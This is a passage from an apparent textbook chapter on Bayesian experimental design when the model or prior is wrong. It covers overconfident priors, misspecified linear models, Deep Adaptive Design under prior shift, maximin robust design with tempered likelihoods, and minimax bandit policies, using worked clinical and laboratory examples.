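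The expected number of successes under any policy differs by at most $N\varepsilon$ between the two priors. A clinic that uses the best policy for the wrong prior therefore loses at most $2N\varepsilon$ successes on average compared with the best policy for the right one. For three patients this limit is 2.3 successes, but the actual average losses are much smaller: 0.075 for the pessimistic policy if the flat prior is right, and 0.34 for the flat-prior policy if the pessimistic prior is right. The limit is informative only when the two priors are close. For Thompson sampling, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues proved in 2021 that the loss can grow with the square of the budget, but no faster.

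### A prior that is too narrow

A prior can also be too confident. Reyes and Powell advise scientists to worry less about their best guess than about stating its uncertainty honestly, and stress that the truth has to lie within the stated spread. They once asked a team how the current in a light-sensitive device depended on the density of nanoparticles on its surface. The team drew a single curve. When challenged, it drew several, but they all started and ended at the same points. A policy based on those curves would assign no information value to a test at either end.

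Suppose an option's true mean is 16, the prior mean is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the prior standard deviation is also 2, five tests bring the estimate to within 1 of the truth on average. If the prior standard deviation is 0.5, it takes 80 tests.

Overconfidence also affects which tests the laboratory runs. In the earlier example with two options, testing option 2 was worth 0.575 when its estimate of 9 had a standard deviation of 3. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the same test is worth practically nothing, so a laboratory following the knowledge gradient tests option 1 instead.

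In the extreme case, the prior excludes the truth. Reyes and Powell sometimes represent an unknown curve by a short list of candidates, each with a probability. Bayes' rule can only rescale those probabilities, so a curve missing from the list always has probability zero. As results come in, the posterior usually concentrates on the candidate that fits the data best, and the experimenter becomes confident in a wrong curve.

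### A model of the wrong form

Widening the prior doesn't help if the model has the wrong form. A linear model of the chemist's molecules, for example, assumes that a fragment has the same effect whatever is attached at the other sites. If two fragments kill cancer cells only in combination, the model can't represent this, and the update attributes part of the unexpected result to noise.

The choice of experiments can hide such an error, because simple parametric models often make extreme settings look most informative, and Reyes and Powell warned that these models are often least accurate there. For the earlier straight line, the most informative plan puts three tests at −1 and three at 1. Suppose the true relationship is a curve that is zero at both ends and rises to 3 in the middle. The results at each end average about zero, so the experimenter concludes that the outcome is near zero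 at every setting. The calculated standard deviation of the estimate at the middle is 0.38, so the true value is about eight standard deviations away. The experimenter can't see this from the data, because the posterior variance in a linear model with normal noise doesn't depend on the results.

Moving one test from each end to the middle would reveal the curve. If the relationship is actually linear, the change reduces the information gained from 2.81 bits to 2.56.

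### Options that nobody has listed

Every method described so far chooses from a given list of experiments, and regret measures performance only against the best option on that list. A laboratory can therefore have zero regret and still miss a much better material that was not on the list.

Reyes and Powell say that scientists routinely credit breakthroughs to serendipity, meaning that somebody ran an experiment wrongly and it worked. In one case, a graduate student made a mistake when ordering a compound. Reyes and Powell treat such accidents as decisions that nobody had recognised as possible, and they advise scientists whose experiments keep failing to ask which choices they have not considered. The theory is little help with this, because it can't assign a value to testing something that isn't in the model. But if the results are poor across the whole list, and worse than the prior predicted,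 that is a warning sign that another fifty tests from the same list may be a bad use of the budget.

### Trained policies under a shifted prior

Policies trained in simulation are especially vulnerable to a wrong model. Hedman and colleagues point out that such a policy relies on the model both to simulate the histories it learns from and to score its choices. Real results may differ from anything in its training.

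One test of a wrong prior used the problem of locating one hidden source with ten measurements. The policies were trained on sources scattered around the centre of the plane, then tested on sources drawn from increasingly different distributions. As the shift grew, Deep Adaptive Design's information gain fell from 7.04 to essentially zero. Step-DAD, which retrains the policy during the experiment, still gained some information, and it gained more than Deep Adaptive Design at every shift tested.

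The test covers one simulated problem in which only the prior was wrong and the formula for the signal was right. Retraining also has a weakness, because the posterior it uses starts from the wrong prior. Hedman and colleagues approximate that posterior with 20,000 samples. If these come from the training prior, only about seven in total will lie more than four units from the centre, so a source that far out would be hard to find even with retraining.

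### Designing against an adversary

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, account for the possibility that the model is wrong when choosing experiments. They imagine an adversary who replaces the assumed model with the one that makes the experiment least informative. The adversary can change both the prior and the way results depend on the truth. It knows the experimenter's policy, but not which design the policy will draw at random. Maximin design chooses the policy with the highest information gain under the adversary's best response.

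An unrestricted adversary would make the results unrelated to the unknown quantities, and every experiment would be worthless. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore keep the adversary's model within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed one. They show that the experimenter should then update by

$$p(\mu\mid W)\;\propto\;p(\mu)\,p(W\mid\mu)^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<1 .$$

The exponent $\alpha$ reduces the weight of the data. It is close to 1 when the adversary has little freedom and approaches 0 as that freedom grows. For $\alpha$ near 1, the measure of a design's value becomes roughly the expected information gain minus $(1-\alpha)/2$ times the variance of the gain, so it penalises designs that are sometimes very informative and sometimes not.

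Abdulsamad and colleagues tested this on two problems in which the model is wrong. In one, the experimenter fits a straight line and assumes normal noise, but the real noise produces extreme results more often. In the other, the experimenter divides 100 people between two versions of a product, whose success rates vary more than the model allows. The table shows the typical error of the final estimates (root mean squared error) over 10,000 simulated experiments, using the best design for each $\alpha$.

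| $\alpha$ | Straight line | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.257 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.256 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.253 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.247 | 0.075 |

Distrusting the model reduced the error by a third in the second problem but made little difference in the first, where a good design mattered far more. With random designs and ordinary updating, the error for the straight line was 0.682. In both problems, the intervals from ordinary updating contained the truth much less often than they should have, and smaller values of $\alpha$ improved their coverage.

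In the second problem, ordinary Bayes puts 41 people in one group and 59 in the other. For $\alpha$ of about 0.15 or less, the robust design puts all 100 in one group, so the estimate for the other version is its prior mean. This worked well in the simulation because the true rates came from the assumed prior. The design protects against a wrong model of the results by relying completely on the prior for the untested version, which would be a poor choice for an experimenter who doubts the prior.

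Robustness makes the estimates less accurate when the model is right, and their formulas can be used to calculate the loss for the six-test straight line. With $\alpha=0.5$, the six tests count as three, and the stated variance of each unknown is 1/4 instead of 1/7. The mean squared error of the estimates rises less, from 0.143 to 0.156. With $\alpha=0.056$, it rises to 0.57, four times the original value. The robust criterion still puts three tests at each end for every value of $\alpha$, so in this example the tests would not reveal a curve in the middle.

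Abdulsamad and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case may lead to overly cautious designs. They also leave open how to adjust $\alpha$ as data arrive and how to plan a whole sequence of experiments this way.

### Choosing the policy with the best worst case

A minimax policy drops the prior and minimises the largest possible loss. Researchers usually apply this rule to regret. It would be useless to the clinic if applied to the number of successes, because the new treatment might never work, so the clinic would always choose the established one.

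For three patients, the minimax policy can be worked out by hand. The clinic tosses a weighted coin. With probability 0.71, it gives the first patient the new treatment and continues with it until the first failure. Otherwise it gives everyone the established treatment. The table shows how many successes are lost by not knowing the new treatment's success rate.

| Policy | Average loss if the flat prior is right | Average loss if Beta(1,3) is right | Largest possible loss |
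|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the flat prior | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Best for Beta(1,3) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.35 |
| Minimax | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The minimax policy loses little if the flat prior is right, but if a pessimistic prior is right, it misses most of the benefit of using that prior.

Adusumilli extended this approach to large budgets in *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments* (2021). The hardest problems for a budget of $N$ have gaps of order $1/\sqrt N$, because larger gaps are easy to detect and smaller ones add little regret. At that scale, as in the approximation by Zhu and colleagues, a differential equation gives the lowest achievable average regret for any given prior. The minimax policy is the best policy for the prior that makes this regret largest. Adusumilli found that Thompson sampling often has about twice the regret of the best policies.

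In a related paper, Adusumilli studied how to test two treatments when each test has a cost and only the final choice matters. The minimax rule divides the tests between the treatments in proportion to the standard deviations of their results. It uses the results only to decide when to stop.

### Whether a worst case is less arbitrary than a prior

A Bayesian can reply that the minimax policy is also a best policy under a particular prior. In the three-patient example, that prior gives a 71 per cent chance that the new treatment never works and a 29 per cent chance that it always works, which hardly any doctor would believe about a real drug.

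The worst case also depends on which possibilities the experimenter allows. If the clinic can rule out success rates above 0.6, the minimax probability of trying the new treatment falls from 0.71 to about 0.23. Deciding what to rule out takes the same kind of knowledge as choosing a prior. Abdulsamad and colleagues similarly call the $\alpha$ in their own method a subjective choice "much like" the choice of prior.

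A Bayesian who doubts a prior can also mix it with another. With three patients, the clinic should try the new treatment only if it gives the flat prior at least 82 per cent of the weight and Beta(1,3) the rest. With 20 patients, a third is enough, because more patients remain to benefit from a success. Mixing makes the doubt explicit, and the budget determines how much it matters, but the clinic still has to choose the weights.

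A record of past predictions is the best evidence for trusting a prior. If a laboratory stated 90 per cent intervals for 20 earlier catalysts and about 18 of the true values fell inside, its next prior deserves some trust. If only 12 did, the intervals were almost certainly too narrow, since well-calibrated intervals would contain 12 or fewer of the true values only about once in 2,400 times. A laboratory with no such record, or whose new problem is unlike its old ones, has more reason to use a minimax policy, especially if missing a discovery would be a serious loss.

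Simulation can show whether the choice of prior matters. The experimenter draws true parameter values from several priors that colleagues would defend and runs each candidate policy on all of them. If one policy does nearly as well as the best under every prior, nobody has to settle which prior is right. If the ranking of policies changes from one prior to the next, as it does for the clinic with three patients, learning more about the prior may help more than any improvement in the policy.
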